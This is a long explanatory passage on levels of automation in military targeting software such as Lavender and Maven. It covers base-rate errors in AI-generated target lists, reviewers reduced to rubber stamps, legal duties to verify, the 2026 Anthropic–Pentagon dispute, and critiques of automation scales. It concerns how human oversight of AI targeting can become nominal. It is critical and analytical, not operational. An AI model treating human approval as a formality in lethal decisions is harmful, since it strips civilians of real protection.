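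### What a target list is

The two accounts of Lavender correspond to different levels of automation because the same list of names can be filtered information, a narrowed set of decisions or a set of recommendations, depending on the office using it.

Suppose an analyst uses the list to choose whose records to read first, then investigates each person and considers what, if anything, to do. The software has automated information analysis, and the decision is at level 1. The Israeli military's description fits this case.

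If a commander has ten aircraft available and chooses ten names from the list, the decision is at level 3, because the software has narrowed a population to a few hundred possible attacks. The commander can still compare the candidates, but is unlikely to choose anyone who is not on the list.

In a third office, the software presents names one at a time, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each. Each name is a single recommendation to attack, which is level 4. If the software passes each accepted name straight to a weapon, the system is at level 5. The officers' account of Lavender is closest to level 4, because people still planned and carried out the strikes.

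The level of automation determines what an investigator has to test. When a system filters information, the main concern is what it discards, such as a note that a building is now a school. When it narrows a set of options, the main concern is which people or alternatives are missing from the list. When it makes recommendations, the main concern is how often reviewers catch a wrong name, which nobody can learn by testing the software alone.

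Whether a target list counts as information or as a recommendation also affects which advice from the 2000 paper applies. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high automation of information analysis if it was reliable, but set level 4 as the ceiling for risky decisions. An armed force therefore faces a looser standard if it describes its list as information than if it describes the same list as recommendations. It is better to classify the list by what reviewers are able and expected to do with a name than by how the manual describes it. The list works as information if reviewers can order more surveillance, ask where a score came from, and set a name aside without having to justify it, but as a recommendation if their form has only "approve" and "reject".

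### A list with 189 names

Reviewers can receive a list of proposed targets that is mostly wrong even when the classifier that produced it is right about almost everyone. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 100 are lawful targets. A classifier finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 people. It has classified 98.9% of the population correctly, but only 90 of the 189 people on its list, or 48%, are lawful targets.

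So much of the list is wrong because lawful targets are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were lawful targets, the same classifier would find 900 and wrongly flag 90, and 91% of its list would be correct. A force that tests its software on a group with many fighters and then uses it on a whole city could therefore greatly overestimate how much of its list is correct, even if the software's error rates stay the same.

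| | Lawful targets on the list | Other people on the list | Share correct | Lawful targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 90 | 99 | 48% | 10 |
| Reviewers remove half the wrong names | 90 | about 50 | 64% | 10 |
| Reviewers remove nine in ten wrong names | 90 | about 10 | 90% | 10 |
| Stricter threshold, no review | 70 | about 20 | 78% | 30 |

Removing half of the errors would spare about 50 people, but more than one in three of the remaining names would still be wrong, even if reviewers never struck off a correct name. To make the list 90% correct, they would have to catch nine errors in ten, which is hard if they can consult only the data that led to the classifier's errors.

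Reviewers never see the ten lawful targets that the classifier missed, so even careful review at this stage cannot find them. They also never see the 9,801 people it correctly left out. Narrowing protects those people, provided that nobody adds them from another source. A wrong name is a much worse mistake here than a missed one, because it may lead to the death of a civilian and anyone nearby, while a missed name may mean losing a military advantage.

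At 20 seconds a name, one person could get through all 189 names in 63 minutes. At an hour a name, it would take 189 hours, or a working week for about five people. That is a modest staff for a decision about 189 lives, but a much larger one would be needed if the software produced a new list every day.

### Software that drafts courses of action

A target list covers only whom or what to attack. Software can also draft a *course of action*, a plan for which unit should do what, with which weapon and when. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* describes a Pentagon demonstration of Maven in which an official clicks on a detection and moves it into a workflow that generates courses of action. In a demonstration of planned features that Palantir published in 2023, an analyst asks an AI assistant about the battlefield in ordinary language, gets several proposed courses of action,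 and carries parts of the plan forward in the same program. A former technology chief of Maven has since said that LLMs can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action.

These draft plans are harder to place on the scale than a ranking of aircraft. No list of all possible plans exists, so the software can't offer the complete set that Table I requires at level 2. If it writes three plans, the result resembles level 3 because the operator has a few options, although the software didn't narrow them down from a longer list. If it writes only one plan, it is operating at level 4.

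An inspector checking what is missing could list the missiles that the filter in the Tactical Tomahawk matrix had excluded, but a language model leaves no such list of the plans it did not write. Three drafts can also look more varied than they are. If an operator asks how to deal with a mobile missile launcher, the software might propose an attack by a drone, by a fighter or by artillery. These options differ in the weapon, but none involves waiting until the launcher leaves a residential street.

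Operators can get around this more easily than with a fixed list, because they can ask for a plan without an attack or rewrite a draft. When they do, they take on part of the work a human does at level 1. Table I has no row for this back-and-forth. The freedom it gives depends on whether operators use it, and one with 40 plans to get through before the evening may not.

### How judgement can disappear while approval remains

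Critics of these systems often say that the human has become a rubber stamp. Their argument has four premises.

1. Reviewers see only the targets that the software proposes, and mostly through evidence that the software has selected.
2. They have little time, and few independent sources, with which to check a proposal.
3. People in that position usually accept what a computer proposes.
4. If reviewers would accept almost any proposal, their approval has almost no influence on whom or what the force attacks.

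If all four are true of a system, nobody is exercising much judgement about individual targets, even though a person has approved every one.

The usual reply to the first premise is that human analysts filter information too. Long before Maven, commanders saw folders compiled by dozens of people, but not what those people had left out. People also built the Minab database and decided not to connect it to the system that held the correction. Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged".

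This reply shows that narrowing is not new, but software can still change how errors arise and spread. A commander can ask an analyst why a building is in the folder. Different analysts also make different mistakes, while one flaw in a program can affect every list it produces, which is why Feldstein expects design flaws to cause outsized problems. Lewis himself warns that AI that only copies existing tasks can make the old kind of error faster.

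A second reply concerns the fourth premise. Human judgement does influence whom the force attacks, because commanders decide which kinds of target to look for and set the score above which someone goes on the list. In the invented example, a stricter threshold raises the share of correct names from 48% to 78% without any review, but also means missing 20 more targets. Setting the threshold is a serious decision, and a commander may make it more carefully than a tired reviewer makes the hundredth decision of a shift.

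But that decision is about a rate of error. The commander who accepts that 22% of the names will be wrong has not judged whether this particular man is a fighter, and if the reviewers approve everything, no one else has either. The reply therefore supports the claim that humans are responsible for the policy, and perhaps for its foreseeable results, but not the claim that a human judged the individual case.

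The third reply is that training and speed may improve accuracy. Cadets at West Point followed wrong advice less often than the public did, which casts some doubt on the third premise. Speed could weaken the second premise, because analysts who no longer spend 97% of their time collecting data could use that time for checking. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

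Those exercises measured output. When a hundredth of the staff produces the same output, each person is responsible for far more targets. Commanders can use the time that software saves for more careful review or for more strikes. In Iran, they appear to have used much of it for more strikes.

There is little evidence on whether the software has made attacks more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased. It found no evidence that the AI had reduced this harm. These findings do not establish that Maven caused the increase, because the United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and it remains secret which strikes used Maven.

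Shabibi also describes an attack in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, a claim the American military rejected. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but people drew the wrong conclusion from it, so better object recognition would not have prevented the mistake.

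The argument correctly describes what can happen, and it depends mostly on its second premise. In the drone experiment, people who couldn't check the robot's advice deferred to it more often than not. A reviewer with time and a separate source of information can reject a proposal for a reason. An armed force could find out whether its own reviewers are able to check proposals by recording how long they take and what they consult, and by slipping some names it knows to be wrong into the queue. A high approval rate would not be enough to tell, since reviewers should approve nearly everything on a nearly perfect list.

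### The duty to verify

Under Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object, so approving a proposed target is not enough by itself. In case of doubt, they must presume that a person is a civilian and that a building such as a school is not in military use. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but the ICRC counts the duty to verify among the customary rules that bind every state.

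The duty falls on people. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law allows them to rely on automated tools for parts of these assessments, but only within limits. States have not settled where those limits are. The law sets no minimum accuracy for a list, but a reviewer who knew that 52% of the names were wrong could hardly claim to have no doubt about a given name. Each name would therefore need evidence beyond its presence on the list.

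"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew facing an incoming missile may have only seconds, because the attacker sets the pace. In a planned opening strike like the one on Iran, the force that verifies the targets also chooses how many to hit on the first day. It would be odd if a force could reduce its duty to verify by giving itself less time. At Minab, the necessary information was easy to find. The school had a website, and satellite images from 2018 showed its playground markings. A UN-backed panel cited the attack among possible American war crimes, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

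### SIPRI's comparison with autonomous weapons

Blanchard and Bruun ask whether governments should regulate decision support systems together with autonomous weapons. They divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, finding and listing targets, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision support systems can be used in all four, although their use for setting high-level objectives is still mostly an aspiration. A study of only the attack phase would therefore miss much of the influence of decision support systems.

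An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessments before activating it, so they may be out of date by the time it strikes. The user of a decision support system can make them for each target, but may rely too much on the computer.

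Human review of proposed targets is safer only as long as the reviewer might reject them. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias can turn reviewers into passive approvers, and that the force is then using the software as a *de facto* autonomous weapon. They stress context, including how cluttered the surroundings are, whether the software has a direct link to a weapon, and who may authorise what. On this view, one headquarters could use Maven as a research tool while another used the same software as nearly an autonomous weapon.

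Governments could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, open a separate process, or take no specific approach. Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences between decision support and autonomous weapons could justify any of these options, and recommend that states consider whether they need a separate process. States that have joined the protocol must check whether a new weapon is lawful before using it, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that it is unclear how far this duty covers software that only advises. The ICRC argues that it does cover such software if the software is part of a weapon or influences how people use one. Maven seems to meet the second condition.

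### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon also had a contract dispute over limits on military AI. Anthropic's model Claude provided Maven's LLM functions, and the Pentagon reportedly used it through Maven in the war against Iran. During renegotiation of a July 2025 contract, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's request to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and to drop terms restricting its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

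On 26 February, two days before the war began, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He wrote that it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. He gave Anthropic until the next day to agree.

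Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's position in a public statement later that day. He wrote that partly autonomous weapons were vital to defending democracies. Fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital too, he wrote, but current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. He also argued that using AI for domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

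The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which obliges Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results at first, according to CSIS. Meanwhile, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to supply their models for classified networks.

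In their statements on fully autonomous weapons, neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic said it wanted Claude to fire weapons unsupervised at that time. They disagreed about who should set the limit. The Pentagon argues that elected governments and the law should decide how a country fights, and that commanders cannot plan around a supplier's conditions. Anthropic argues that a company knows the weaknesses of its own product and may decline to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. A law or a published directive could address both concerns better than a contract, which binds only one supplier and lapses when the Pentagon chooses another.

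The disputed term on weapons concerned full autonomy. Either side's wording would have allowed any lawful use of Claude to sort intelligence, rank targets or draft a course of action for a person to approve, however little time that person had to review it.

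## Whether one number can describe a weapon's autonomy

One level could not describe Maven, because the software does more of the work in some functions than in others. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board panel of retired senior officers, technologists and academics advised the Pentagon to stop debating the definitions of levels.

The panel thought the armed forces should use autonomy "more aggressively", as the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) reports, although an earlier task force of the same board had found that the Patriots in Iraq had too much autonomy. It objected that people had turned Sheridan's scale into a plan for developing new systems. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) quotes this criticism with approval and adds seven objections.

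### Several functions at once

According to the task force, people often misread the scale as meaning that "a vehicle operates at a single level of autonomy". During a mission, many functions run at once, and each can divide the work between human and computer differently. A patrol drone might correct its height without approval, propose a route for approval, and leave the choice of target to its operator. A specification that calls it "a level 5 drone" doesn't make clear which of these functions needs approval.

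Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens would not have described a weapon's autonomy with one number, since they asked for a separate degree of automation for each of the four functions. Even four ratings can be too few, because operating a weapon involves more than one kind of decision. In April 2003 the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles while their launchers were on standby, and no row of Table I describes that combination.

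Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 American aviation report on airlines whose written policies set strictly defined levels of cockpit automation. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system independently, and the combinations have no natural order from low to high. After trying the levels in service, several airlines dropped them and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

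A level is still precise if it is stated for a specific decision. "Level 5 for weapon release" means that nothing fires without human approval, regardless of what the autopilot is doing.

Wickens combines the functions and levels into one overall degree of automation, the quantity on which the lumberjack effect is based. Kaber (2019) reports in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* that Wickens, in a 2018 journal exchange about levels, described this degree as emerging from the two together. Wickens also accepted that the models need both simplifying and elaborating, because people's responses change abruptly at some points as automation increases. His approach works well for comparing two versions of a console if one automates more of some function and no less of any other. It is harder to apply when one console scores threats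 and leaves the response to the operator, while another shows raw radar data and recommends a response.

### What people and machines need from each other

Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish two meanings of autonomy. *Self-sufficiency* is the ability to manage without help, and *self-directedness* is freedom from outside control. NASA's engineers gave the early Mars rovers less freedom than the rovers could have handled, because a failure would have been so expensive. The US Army gave the Patriot more freedom than its abilities justified when it relied on the system's automatic mode in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

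The ten levels measure a weapon's self-directedness, so the number alone doesn't show how competent the weapon is. A weapon that fires without giving a human the chance to approve or veto is at level 7 or above, whether or not it can tell an airliner from a bomber. Parasuraman and colleagues address competence by making the automation's reliability one of their criteria for choosing a level.

Bradshaw and colleagues also object to the idea that work is a fixed quantity, so that giving some of it to a machine leaves the human with that much less. Automating part of a job creates new work in coordinating the human and the machine. If software takes over tracking, for instance, it has to show which tracks are doubtful, and the operator has to learn what makes a track doubtful. They argue that partners in a task, human or machine, must be able to observe, understand and predict one another. They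 use David Woods's phrase "strong silent automation" for machines that work capably but don't show people what they are doing or will do next.

The loss of the F-18 fits this criticism. A level 6 rating would have correctly described the batteries' automatic mode, but not whether the tactical director knew it was on.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also considered coordination, so they disagree with Bradshaw and colleagues mainly about where the designer should start. In the 2000 procedure, the designer proposes a level of automation and then checks whether it would harm the operator. Bradshaw and colleagues would have the designer start with what the people and the machine need from each other, and divide the work accordingly.

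### More automation with more control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that a single scale from human control to full automation makes designers choose between the two unnecessarily. He admits that one of his own textbooks used such a scale. He replaces it with a chart that has automation on one axis and human control on the other.

A surgical robot can be high on both automation and human control, because its automation lets the surgeon make more precise cuts in places that are hard to reach. Airbags and defensive weapons are high on automation and low on human control, since nobody has time to intervene. Shneiderman puts land mines low on both. They fit poorly on a single scale, which implies that a device with very little automation leaves people with a lot of control.

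A mine would be near level 10 in Table I, because it detonates without human approval and its owner can't stop it with a command. Its position on Shneiderman's automation axis is different because that axis reflects how much a device can do, while the ten levels reflect what it may do without permission.

For a single decision, though, more automation does mean less human control. Moving a missile's launch decision from level 5 to level 7 necessarily removes the operator's power to approve the launch. Automation and control can increase together when the extra automation is in another function. Better guidance, for example, automates the missile's flight and gives the person who chose the target more control over what it hits.

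Shneiderman writes that the four functions of the 2000 paper refined the levels but still implied that full automation is the goal. This criticism is unfair to the paper, which set level 4 as the ceiling for risky decisions. It applies better to people who treat level 10 as the goal.

### Guidance for designers

The Defense Science Board's task force found levels unproductive as a development plan, partly because higher levels aren't always harder to build. A programmer could turn a level 5 console into a level 6 console by adding a countdown that fires the weapon when it reaches zero, so a defence ministry that pays for that step might get little more than a timer. Making a level 3 console that removes only useless responses could take years.

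In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan answers that he and Verplank never intended the levels as design guidance. That is a good defence of their 1978 report, but it doesn't cover the 2000 paper, which Parasuraman and colleagues wrote for designers. The guidance in the 2000 paper comes from its criteria, not from the levels, so a designer who copies Table I without the criteria has no way to choose among the ten levels it describes.

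David Kaber, who with Endsley had drawn up the ten levels that include the "rigid system", opened the 2018 exchange. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the criticisms he discussed included that some levels should never be used and that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber wanted to repair the approach by adding to each level a description, for designers, of how well operators perform, how hard they work and how much they notice, both in normal use and when something goes wrong.

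Jamieson and Skraaning replied that nobody has the data for this. They quote a 1985 warning that methods for dividing work between people and machines depend on large amounts of data about human performance, and that these data "do not now exist, and they probably never will". They also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a software architect asked whether anyone found levels useful and got no positive answer. One workshop proves little, but the attendees were engineers building automation, the people the levels are supposed to help.

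According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber wanted to keep levels of automation because they are handy and because researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the lack of an alternative is a weak reason to trust a prediction. Handiness is a better reason to keep the levels, since a short vocabulary can be useful even if it predicts nothing.

Sheridan's reply was more pessimistic than Kaber's article. He argued that making a science of how to divide functions between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective", and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". He thereby conceded that levels can't tell a designer what to build, though they may still describe what somebody has built. According to Kaber's summary, Cummings similarly thought levels were useful for classifying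 systems but not for designing them.

In 2019 Kaber recommended the original levels for the concept stage, when designers list possible ways to divide the work. For detailed design and testing, he recommended other methods or much more detailed levels.

### Two weapons at level 7

Even a level assigned to a specific decision leaves out most of what a commander would want to know about a weapon. If two hypothetical systems each choose a target, fire, and report immediately afterwards, both are at level 7 for each attack.

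One system is a gun that defends a ship by firing at fast objects heading for it. The crew switches the gun on when a missile is approaching and off 40 seconds later. The other system is a group of 12 armed drones that searches a city for six hours and attacks vehicles that look like rocket launchers.

| | Ship's gun | City search |
|---|---|---|
| Level for each attack | 7 | 7 |
| Area | Within 2 km of the ship | 100 square kilometres |
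| Duration | 40 seconds | 6 hours |
| Type of target | Fast objects heading for the ship | Vehicles shaped like a rocket launcher |
| Attacks possible at once | 1 | 12 |
| Who set the rules, and when | The crew, minutes earlier | Staff at a headquarters, the day before |

Suppose both systems wrongly attack one in every 10,000 objects that they should leave alone. If three such objects come near the ship each time the gun is on, the crew can expect one wrong attack in about 3,300 uses. If the drones examine 20,000 harmless vehicles in an afternoon, they will wrongly attack two of them on average. The drones' error rate would probably be higher too, since a city is more cluttered than the sea.

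A level 7 report is less useful for preventing further attacks when several happen at once. The gun's crew can read one report and switch the gun off before it fires at anything else, while several other drones may already be diving by the time someone at the headquarters has read the first drone's report.

The rules also become less reliable the further ahead people set them. The ship's crew can see roughly what will be near the gun for the next 40 seconds. The headquarters staff had to guess what would be on the city's streets the following afternoon, and might not have expected a line of civilian crane trucks.

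Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, stresses that people set the limits for both close-in guns and loitering munitions. Operators of a close-in gun like the Phalanx choose minimum and maximum values for features such as a target's speed and angle of approach, and the gun will destroy even a friendly object that falls within them. People also program the target profile of a loitering munition. Schraagen concludes that a weapon's autonomy always has bounds, and that these bounds make human control possible.

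That is right but incomplete, because the bounds give control only over what the person setting them can foresee. Schraagen acknowledges that a broad area and a general class of target raise the risk of harming bystanders and of false matches. Table I leaves out whoever wrote the city drones' target profile, though that person had more influence over who would die than the operator who reads the reports.

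Sheridan and Verplank could fairly answer that they wrote the levels for one decisive step. Both ratings are correct for that step, but it is a mistake to treat either as a description of the weapon.

### Delegating tasks

Chris Miller, who developed the idea with Parasuraman, suggests describing automation in the terms a supervisor uses to delegate work to a subordinate. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a delegation consists of a task, some resources, and a degree of authority over each.

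One of his examples is the order "Overfly target", which means flying an aircraft close enough to a target to photograph it. The operator can give the whole order and let software plan the rest, order only the flight to the target, or specify each point on the route. Automation increases when the software takes on a broader task, acts with more authority, or controls more resources. Its authority can vary within one mission. For example, the software might be free to use a company's own drone but need permission to use the battalion's.

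Miller lists seven degrees of authority, from none to full. Some resemble rows of Table I, but two cover cases the table omits. With "override" authority, the software proceeds unless the supervisor intervenes, which the supervisor can do even after the action has begun. This covers a Patriot operator who aborts a missile in flight. With "monitor" authority, the person makes the plan and the software flags problems with it, as a system would have done if it had warned the captain of the Vincennes that the airliner was climbing.

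For the city search, a commander could delegate the flying with full authority, delegate the choice of streets but require reports, and require approval for each attack. The order could also release four drones, hold back eight, and forbid attacks near a hospital or after three o'clock. The order would then cover most of the rows missing from a level 7 rating.

The ship's gun is harder to fit. Miller mentions standing rules of engagement that require a human to approve every weapons release, so software could never be given more than "approval" authority for it. A gun that fires by itself would break such a rule, so the navy would need to write an exception.

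Delegation also describes what operators are permitted to do better than what they understand. An operator may be allowed to override an attack but unable to tell that it is going wrong. Miller concedes that an intervention may come too late or make the system unstable, and leaves such problems to experiments and the supervisor.

### Designing for interdependence

Someone following Bradshaw and Johnson and colleagues would start from that weakness. For each part of the city search, the designer would ask what the software can do, what people know that it doesn't, and what has to pass between them. The results might look like this beside Miller's approach:

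| Part of the search | Authority the commander delegates | What people and software need from each other |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Full | The map shows where each drone will go next, and staff can close a street to all of them |
| Finding vehicles | Act and report | The software shows doubtful matches, and staff enter the routes of known convoys |
| Attacking | Approval | The operator sees the evidence and its age, and can ask for another look |

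The third column would make it possible to give the software information about the crane trucks. A commander could fill in the second column correctly and still send drones whose operators had no way to pass that information to the software.

For the ship's gun, people can do almost nothing during the 40 seconds, so the designer would look at the hour before. In that hour, the crew could tell the system which friendly aircraft were due back, and the system could show which recent tracks would have met its firing limits. Everyone whose orders affect the gun would also need to see that it was on.

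Interdependence is more useful for designing a console, but it produces a long list of requirements and sets no limit, such as a ban on firing without approval. A commander writing an order or a diplomat drafting a rule needs to state what the software may do, and can do so more directly in terms of delegation.

Opponents of the scale also disagree with each other about what should replace it. Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers are teammates or "co-active partners", which he attributes to Johnson and colleagues, because he thinks designers should make clear that people are responsible. The console in the table doesn't depend on settling this, because an operator needs to see where the drones are going whether they count as partners or tools.

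A designer can use levels of automation and still design for interdependence. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* breaks a job into tasks, then assigns a level to each information-processing stage of a task. The paper presents this approach as compatible with coactive design, the method that Johnson and colleagues built around interdependence.

### How people use the scale now

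Researchers who use levels today often mix several in one system. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* found only five of the ten levels in use. It includes a chart-design program that works at level 3 in one module, where it offers several alternatives, and at level 4 in another, where it offers a single next step.

The review also suggests that assigning a level takes judgement. Two researchers separately labelled each of the 36 systems on seven attributes, including the level of automation. Before they discussed their differences, their labels overlapped by an average of 45% to 74%, depending on the attribute. They worked from published descriptions of office software, while an outsider rating a weapon usually has much less information.

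Voyager, a program that designs a chart by itself and shows it to the user, was at the top of the range they found, at level 7, the same level as the ship's gun and the city search. Its developers chose a lower level for the next version so that users could specify part of the chart themselves. A bad chart wastes a few seconds of the user's time, so the number doesn't indicate what is at stake either.

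In the Netherlands, *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) fitted levels to the observe, orient, decide and act cycle that military planners often use. It used an eight-level scale from NASA, so its numbers don't match those in Table I. Two naval experts tried two consoles for supervising uncrewed boats in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. At NASA's level 4, the software proposed tasks and the human selected one. At level 6, the software created and carried out tasks, and the human could intervene only once they had begun.

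Neither console was clearly better throughout, so the researchers built a mixed version with more automation for observing and interpreting, and less for deciding and for actions that could escalate a conflict. Two more experts tried it, and the evaluations supported using different levels for different steps. Four people are too few to establish much, but the result is consistent with the 2000 paper's advice to automate information handling more readily than risky decisions.

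The Dutch design also shows that a label can obscure whether software needs a person's approval to act. The team calls its level 4 "human-approved" and counts the operator as in the loop. But if the operator hasn't responded when a visible countdown ends, the software carries out its own proposal. In Table I that is level 6, which gives the operator a limited time to veto. Designers can lock critical tasks into this mode so that nobody can switch them to a more automatic one during a mission, but the software would still act if the operator didn't respond in time.
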